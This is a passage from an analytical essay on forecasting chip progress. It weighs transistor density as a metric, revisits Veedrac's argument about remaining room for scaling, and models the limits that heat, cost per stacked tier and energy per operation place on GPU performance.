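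Design can also raise a chip's density. AMD's MI355X does twice as many matrix calculations per compute unit as the MI300X in the same total area. Ahmad and colleagues attribute most of the MI355X's higher transistor density to the newer process, but AMD also designed its own cells and packed them more tightly. This makes it harder to isolate progress in manufacturing, but it matters less in a forecast of GPU speed, where improvements in layout count too.

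In practice, manufacturers often don't publish the inputs. TSMC's paper on N2 gives neither pitches nor an SRAM cell size, and most of its graphs have no units. Jones measured the bars on one graph, which was missing from the final version of the paper, and found that they implied a 55 per cent gain in power efficiency over N3, although TSMC had announced 30 per cent.

Teardown firms can measure the pitches, and anyone with a chip can measure its area, but calculating density also requires a transistor count. Schilling reports in *Apple A20 Pro* that Apple's newest phone chip is the same size as its predecessor even though it contains more. Density must have risen, but we can't tell by how much without transistor counts for both chips.

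The broadest objection to density is that it leaves out speed, power and cost. Jones ranks TSMC first for density among the 2 nm-class processes, but Intel first for performance. Designers sometimes give up density for performance. For the fastest cores of one phone chip, MediaTek chose a 54 nm gate pitch over the 48 nm pitch that the process also offers, and gained 4.6 per cent in performance at the same leakage.

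Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Moore that no single number could capture how good a node is, but he thought an imperfect measure that everyone agreed on would be more useful than node names. His objection to a single number applies to process size at least as much as to density, and is a reason for forecasters to model speed, power and cost separately.

### How much room is left

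In 2021 the online commentator Veedrac used density to argue that claims about the end of scaling understate what is physically possible. The density of leading chips had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated predictions that it would stop. (Veedrac also put the total gain at more than 30 million-fold, but doubling every 2.5 years for 50 years gives only about a million-fold.)

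Veedrac estimated the remaining room by first noting that the IRDS roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of GPUs at the time. Veedrac added that manufacturers could then stack transistors. A hundred tiers, each 40 micrometres thick, would make a chip 4 mm tall with about 100 trillion transistors. The chip would still have about two billion silicon atoms per transistor, so the size of atoms would not be an obstacle.

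The first part now looks much too optimistic. The B300 is about 2.4 times as dense as the GPUs of 2021, and density would have to rise another eightfold by 2028 to match it. Even the densest logic on TSMC's A14 would have only about 385 million transistors per square millimetre, based on the estimate for N2 and the announced gain over it.

Veedrac accepted much of this in a late 2025 retrospective. The 3 nm generation had raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35 per cent, and Veedrac admitted giving too little weight to the stall in SRAM. Veedrac thought the evidence was compatible with either view but favoured a slowdown.

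No 2 nm chips had been released when Veedrac wrote the retrospective. *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone* (Chen, 2026) reports that Apple introduced its first, the M6, in August 2026. But N2 was unlikely to restore the old trend. At one doubling every 2.5 years, density would have risen 1.7-fold in the two years between the start of N3E production and the start of N2 production, compared with the announced 1.15-fold.

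The argument about stacking is still untested, and Veedrac described it as too speculative to judge. It supports the claim that physics leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show when anyone will achieve that improvement.

### Tiers, heat and cost

A single tier of transistors has a maximum density. SemiWiki estimates that channels less than 1 nm thick could allow a gate pitch of about 30 nm, and that CFETs could reduce cell height to about 50 nm. Together, these changes would give about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, almost five times the estimate for N2.

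When transistor density would reach 1,500 million per square millimeter depends mostly on the assumed growth rate. Starting from N2's level in 2025, it would get there in about 2033 at the 3.7-year doubling time implied by Epoch AI's GPU data, or in about 2046 at the 9.5-year doubling time implied by TSMC's mixed figures.

Density counts every transistor above a square millimetre of chip, so stacking transistors in ten tiers gives ten times the density of a single tier, even if each transistor stays the same size. Atomic dimensions don't limit the number of tiers, so a forecaster who uses density has to model what does, mainly heat and cost.

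If every tier runs at the same speed and uses the same energy per operation, doubling the number of tiers doubles the heat that has to leave through the same surface. If cooling doesn't improve, the number of busy tiers can double only as fast as the energy per operation halves, which for GPUs has been about every 2.7 years.

One critic of Veedrac's essay argued that power already limits GPUs, so extra transistors would mostly sit idle. Veedrac replied that GPUs run well above their most efficient speed, and that designers could run more transistors at lower speeds. Both points are reasonable, but slowing down helps only until the chip reaches its most efficient speed. Beyond that, adding tiers again requires more cooling or less energy per operation.

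Idle transistors use power too. Ho and colleagues multiply a published leakage figure by the H100's 80 billion transistors and get 520 watts, close to the whole chip's design power. Actual leakage must be much lower, since the H100 uses most of its power to calculate, and they cite a 2014 study that put leakage below 2 per cent. Depending on which figure is used, an idle tier could use almost no power or most of the power budget.

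The effect of stacking on cost depends on how much of the work the tiers share and how often each one fails:

cost per working transistor ∝ (shared cost + tiers × cost per tier) / (tiers × yield^tiers)

Suppose the shared cost of a hypothetical chip equals the cost of one tier, and each tier has a 90 per cent chance of working. Working transistors are then 17 per cent cheaper with two tiers than with one, and 18 per cent cheaper with three. The savings shrink as more tiers are added. With seven, each working transistor costs more than on a single-tier chip, so stacking could continue but would no longer make computing cheaper.

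Even without stacking, density gains no longer guarantee cheaper transistors. In 2020, New Electronics' *A question of scale* reported a forecast by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, that wafers would become 13 per cent more expensive per node while transistors became 32 per cent cheaper. For both to happen, density must rise about 1.66-fold per node. N2 raises density only 1.15-fold, so if wafer prices rose by the same 13 per cent, transistors would be only 2 per cent cheaper. SemiWiki expects logic transistors to become more expensive at 2 nm, and again at the first CFET node.

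### Starting from energy

Ho and colleagues' 2023 estimate of the maximum energy efficiency avoids extrapolating a size at all. The core of their model has one term for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

*Q* is the energy per switch and *N* is the number of switches. *C* is the wire capacitance per unit length, *L* is the average wire length, *W* is the number of wires charged, and *V* is the voltage.

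The estimate of *Q* starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. Reliable switching needs one or two orders of magnitude more. For *N*, Ho and colleagues counted about 300 transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Roughly 10 per cent of them switch in a typical operation, so the lower end of the range is 30. The upper end, 3,000, allows for control circuits and more frequent switching.

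That allowance is realistic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

Ho and colleagues assume average wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nm and wire voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With every input at the geometric midpoint of its range, transistor switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, so better transistors alone could at most halve the total energy.

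Transistor spacing still affects this estimate because it affects the length of the wires. At the H100's density, transistors are on average about 100 nm apart. Wires as short as 12.5 nm would probably require much denser chips or stacked tiers.

The central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule is for 4-bit numbers. Assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the estimate falls to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits and about 7 × 10^13 at 32 bits, so a 700-watt GPU could reach 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP32. That is at least 50 times the plateau for top GPUs in Epoch AI's 2022 forecast. If both estimates are right, the number of transistors will limit GPU performance long before energy does.

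The energy estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. At one doubling every 2.7 years, an error of that size would move the mid-2040s date for reaching the limit by about six years in either direction. The limit applies only to conventional chips, which turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover some of that energy, but Ho and colleagues left them out because these circuits would require a very different kind of chip.
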